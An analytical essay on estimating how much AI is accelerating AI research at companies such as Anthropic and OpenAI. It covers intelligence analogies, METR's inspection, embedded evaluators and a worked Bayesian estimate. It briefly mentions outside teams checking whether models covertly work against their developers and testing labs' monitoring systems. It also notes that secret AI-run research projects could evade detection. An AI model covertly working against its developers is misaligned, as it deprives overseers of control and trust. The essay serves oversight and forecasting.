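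Some secrets are easier to pass on than others. Klaus Fuchs could write down a bomb design, and an AI researcher could write down a new training method, but judgement about which ideas are worth trying is harder to convey. Stolen ideas also help less if progress depends mainly on having more chips. Someone who only wants to estimate how fast a company is progressing needs simpler facts, such as how many AI agents it runs and how long a typical project used to take.

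But insiders can be badly wrong about the speed itself. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the whole company's. A spy who copied the poll accurately would have given outsiders a number about six times METR's figure of 1.9. Igor Kurchatov could have his physicists repeat the measurements that Soviet spies stole, but outsiders have no similar way to check an employee's impression.

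### Whether AI research is harder to detect than a weapons program

Scher thinks it is, partly because the research needs so few chips. He cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. About half of the advances took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents of computing to develop. That amounts to a single server drawing about 8 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect.

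Automation could make detection harder still. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project would need chips but few human experts, so fewer people could leak information. These systems are also easy to copy and have no former colleagues who might notice that they are missing.

The first reply is that developers have to test important ideas at scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances give different benefits at different scales. A secret project might therefore invent a method on one server but would need a much larger cluster to learn whether it was worth using. This is a good reply for a secret project, but it does not help much with a known company, which runs large clusters every day and could run the test without building anything new.

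A second reply is that staff move between companies and talk. If enough people work on a project, this is likely to expose its existence and perhaps its methods. It is a less reliable way to learn how fast the research is going, as the Slack polls showed.

Companies also gain from announcing progress, because it attracts investors, customers and recruits. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish claims about how much AI contributes to their research, whereas Soviet officials did not tell the Americans how quickly they were producing plutonium. But the incentive to announce progress doesn't ensure that the claims are accurate, and a company may prefer to report a lower figure when a higher one would cause trouble.

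Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much wording can matter. The company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its own estimate more likely too high than too low, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the evidence supported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

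Scher's argument is therefore strongest for a small, secret project, especially one that relies mostly on AI systems to do the research. It is weaker for the large developers, whose existence, staff and data centers are public. For them, the harder task is to measure how fast their research is moving.

### Estimating a rate

One measurement of a rocket can be enough, but detecting a speed-up takes at least three readings, because it means comparing the gain in one period with the gain in an earlier one. Small errors in the readings become large errors in that comparison. Suppose an index of the performance of a company's models stands at 100, 110 and 130 in three successive years, so that the yearly gain doubles from 10 to 20. If each reading could be wrong by 2 points, the gains might really be 14 and 16, or 6 and 24, so the second gain could be anywhere from 1.1 to 4 times the first.

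The answer also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

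A faster pace may have causes other than AI, so detecting one doesn't settle whether AI is accelerating research. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain.

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, but no comparable event marks when AI research speeds up. A company's research speed-up could rise from 1.5x to 2x over several months without any event that an outsider could detect. To check their predictions, forecasters would have to agree beforehand on an index and a threshold, and they might still dispute the result.

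The company itself may not know how much AI is speeding up its research. Soviet leaders knew how many ICBM launchers they had, so the Americans could in principle have stolen the correct number. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying after METR's report that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about how to combine it, so even a spy with full access would have obtained only a range of estimates.

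### Inspection instead of inference

Inspectors can at least see the evidence the company has. METR began with documents, and in May 2026 it published a review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research (METR, 2026). From 12 August to 29 October it examined training data, computing, staffing and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The inspection changed some minds. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These forecasts suggest that well-informed people guessed too low without the internal data, but they don't prove it, because METR's estimate is uncertain and the forecasts may not measure quite the same thing as its index.

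Outside readers still have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. METR could say what kind of evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. Readers of a declassified intelligence estimate are in a similar position when censors have removed the sources, but here the organisation under inspection chose what to remove.

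In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access". ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that METR's study of research speed was separate from this commitment and had begun well before it.

Anthropic has carried out part of its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is a more doubtful choice. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of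 evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and the assessors' own announcements describe their tasks.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
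|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, checking whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour |
| METR | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring systems planned |
| Goodfire | Studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

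This access is more limited than an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules would make it hard to learn from people who come forward without permission, the kind of source who mattered most in the atomic bomb cases.

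Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that, under its terms with OpenAI, the company may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how any deletions affect its conclusions.

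None of the four announced tasks at OpenAI is to measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Until that changes, outsiders will have to infer OpenAI's research speed from what it publishes and releases.

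## A worked outside estimate of a hidden AI research speed-up

An outsider can still make a rough estimate of a company's research speed from public evidence. This example uses Anthropic in October 2026. The evidence is real, but all the probabilities are illustrative. The calculation leaves out METR's inside study until the last step, so the study can serve as a check.

### Step 1: Define the quantity

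Staff can work much faster while the company's models improve only a little faster. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI progress depends on computing power, data and research work, and that AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. Doubling progress therefore takes much more than doubling research work. If progress rose with the square root of research work, for example, doubling progress would take four times the work.

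This section estimates the speed-up in overall progress, meaning how much faster Anthropic's models improve because of AI assistance. Anthropic defines its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in similar terms. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company will consider the threshold crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

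The three hypotheses are speed-ups of 1.2, 2 and 5 times, with starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The 60% is in line with Ryan Greenblatt's low forecast for 2026. Each hypothesis stands for a band of values, with boundaries at √(1.2 × 2), or about 1.5, and √(2 × 5), or about 3.2.

### Step 2: Gather the public evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and worked fully autonomously on none. Anthropic calculated these shares from Slack messages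 and other internal records, which outsiders cannot check.

In July, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In August, the company said its pace still had not doubled but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.

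Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best public score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, with no obvious change of pace in 2026.

**Feedback loops.** Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues calculated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over that period, as they reported, the gain would be about 9% a point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. To reach 15%, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

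In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors called this calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is also evidence about whether a speed-up would sustain itself, and is of little use for estimating how large it already is. A company could have a large speed-up and a weak feedback loop, so the calculation below leaves this evidence out. It would matter more in a forecast for 2027.

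In newer figures, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's researchers are also using agents far more. In a chart that Willison (2026) reproduced, the median researcher's daily use rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth in late August and $2,400 worth by October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Usage could rise like this without any gain in research speed.

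In response to a more useful question in OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, and output is proportional to staff, the agents multiply each person's output by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. This is far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls, perhaps because people answer more carefully when they have to imagine giving something up.

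### Step 3: Update the probabilities

The analyst next judges how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. Anthropic's index fits a wide range of speed-ups. Suppose that AI saves four-fifths of the time on the 26% of work it leads, a tenth of the time on the 64% where it collaborates, and nothing on the last 10%. The work would then take 0.052 + 0.576 + 0.1, or about 73%, of the original time, making it 1.4 times as fast. If collaboration saved half the time instead, the work would be 2.1 times as fast. In both cases, progress would speed up by less than the work.

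A rise like the one in the index would therefore be unsurprising if the true speed-up were 2, and less likely if it were 1.2. The example uses 0.3 as the probability of such a rise for a speed-up of 1.2, 0.6 for 2 and 0.8 for 5.

The steady public trend, by contrast, is evidence against a large speed-up. If Anthropic had led the field and its pace had doubled six months ago, the best score would now be about 7 points above the old trend line. A fivefold speed-up would have put it about 29 points above, and a 1.2-fold speed-up only about 1.5 points above, which would be hard to notice. The probability of seeing a steady trend is 0.8 for a 1.2-fold speed-up, 0.5 for a twofold one and 0.2 for a fivefold one. The last is above zero because a new method takes time to reach a released model, and because another company may have the best score.

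Multiplying across each row gives a product for each hypothesis, and dividing each product by their total, 0.25, gives the updated probability.

| Speed-up | Starting probability | Rising index | Steady trend | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.144 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 6% |

The two pieces of evidence nearly cancel out, and the analyst ends up close to the starting point.

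### Step 4: Test the estimate

The weakest assumption is that released models reveal how good the company's best models are. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its strongest model until then, and did not plan to release it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues more broadly that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. If the best models stay inside the company for six months, the public trend will look steady for the first six months of a speed-up, however large it is.

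An analyst who takes this seriously should move the three probabilities for the steady trend closer together, say to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The products become 0.126, 0.108 and 0.040, which sum to 0.274, and the updated probabilities are 46%, 39% and 15%. The chance of a fivefold speed-up has more than doubled, although the analyst has learned nothing new about Anthropic's research.

Anthropic's own figures need a different correction, because they are not independent. Besides the index, the company has reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code it adds to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), and that its staff felt four times as productive. The index, the code share and the staff survey all come from one company and describe the same people using the same tools, so it is safer to multiply by 0.3, 0.6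 and 0.8 once than three times. The survey adds particularly little, because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR raised this problem, along with doubts about sample size, questions and framing, when it reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

OpenAI's figures are a second source, but they describe a different company that has similar reasons to publish. If they were slightly more likely under the two higher speed-ups (0.6 each) than under a speed-up of 1.2 (0.5), the probability of 1.2 would fall only from 46% to about 42%.

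The analyst should also try other starting probabilities. The table gives the result of each change.

| Version | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Step 3 | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Allowing for unreleased models | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| The same, wrongly counting Anthropic's figures three times | 15% | 51% | 34% |
| Allowing for unreleased models, with equal starting probabilities | 22% | 37% | 41% |

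The last row matters most. With equal starting probabilities, a fivefold speed-up comes out as the most likely of the three, so its low probability in the main estimate comes almost entirely from the starting assumption rather than the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that such extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

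A separate reason to keep the starting probability of a fivefold speed-up low is that if AI saves no time on a tenth of the work, it has to make the rest nine times as fast to reach fivefold overall. That is hard to reconcile with an index in which Claude leads only 26% of the work.

### Step 5: Consider motives, write a range and set a date

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to prefer a high figure. But crossing its threshold would also burden the company. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development by the time its pace doubles. Its admission in August that it was less confident of being below the threshold therefore deserves more weight than a boast about productivity.

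The company's statement to investors is harder to interpret. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies tend to err on the side of listing risks in such filings, because shareholders can sue over omissions. Outside commentators have motives too. Linch, for example, considers the speed-up "incredibly dangerous" and wants readers to be alarmed.

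Motives should affect how much weight a figure gets, but they do not justify an arbitrary correction at the end, because the analyst rarely knows which motive had the most influence.

From public evidence alone, the analyst could estimate a 46% chance that the speed-up was below about 1.5, a 39% chance that it was between 1.5 and 3.2, and a 15% chance that it was higher. This range is wide because the evidence does not support a narrower one.

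METR's estimate of 1.9, for which Rodriguez gives a range of 1.3 to 3, can serve as a check. METR thought that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, its contribution is 0.72, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period METR used for comparison.

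A speed-up of 1.7 is in the middle band but near its lower edge. If the chances of METR getting such a result were 0.25, 0.7 and 0.1 under the three hypotheses, their probabilities would become 28%, 68% and 4%. The inside study would count much more strongly against a fivefold speed-up than the public evidence does. The analyst would then estimate that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's progress by between 1.5 and 3.2 times, with about a one in four chance of a smaller speed-up and a small chance of a larger one.

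The estimate should come with a list of what would change it. Some of the items below are among the data that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish. The spending measure comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

| New evidence | How it would change the estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases its internal models and the public index jumps well above its trend | Raises the chance of a speed-up of 2 or more |
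| Anthropic releases them and the index stays on its trend | Raises the chance of 1.2 |
| The share of technical advances that AI systems produced | Replaces the guesses about how much time AI saves |
| The share of research spending that goes to computers and other capital instead of staff | A sharp rise would suggest that AI is taking over research work |
| Managers' estimates of how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both | If extra staff would help little, faster AI researchers may not help much either |
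| A trial that gives some research teams a newer model than others | Measures the gain directly |

A reasonable date for scoring the estimate is 31 October 2027. By then, most of the models Anthropic was using internally a year earlier should be public or obsolete, and outsiders can look for a bend in the public index. METR's embedded team may also have published a better figure for October 2026.

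The analyst has to settle the definition beforehand. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, while the company, in its filing, treats the crossing as still ahead. Two forecasters with those views could agree on every number and still disagree about who was right. The simplest rule is to find which of the three bands contains the best independent estimate of the speed-up caused by AI, and to give the forecast a Brier score on that basis. If nobody has published an independent estimate by the scoring date, the analyst should record the forecast as unscored.
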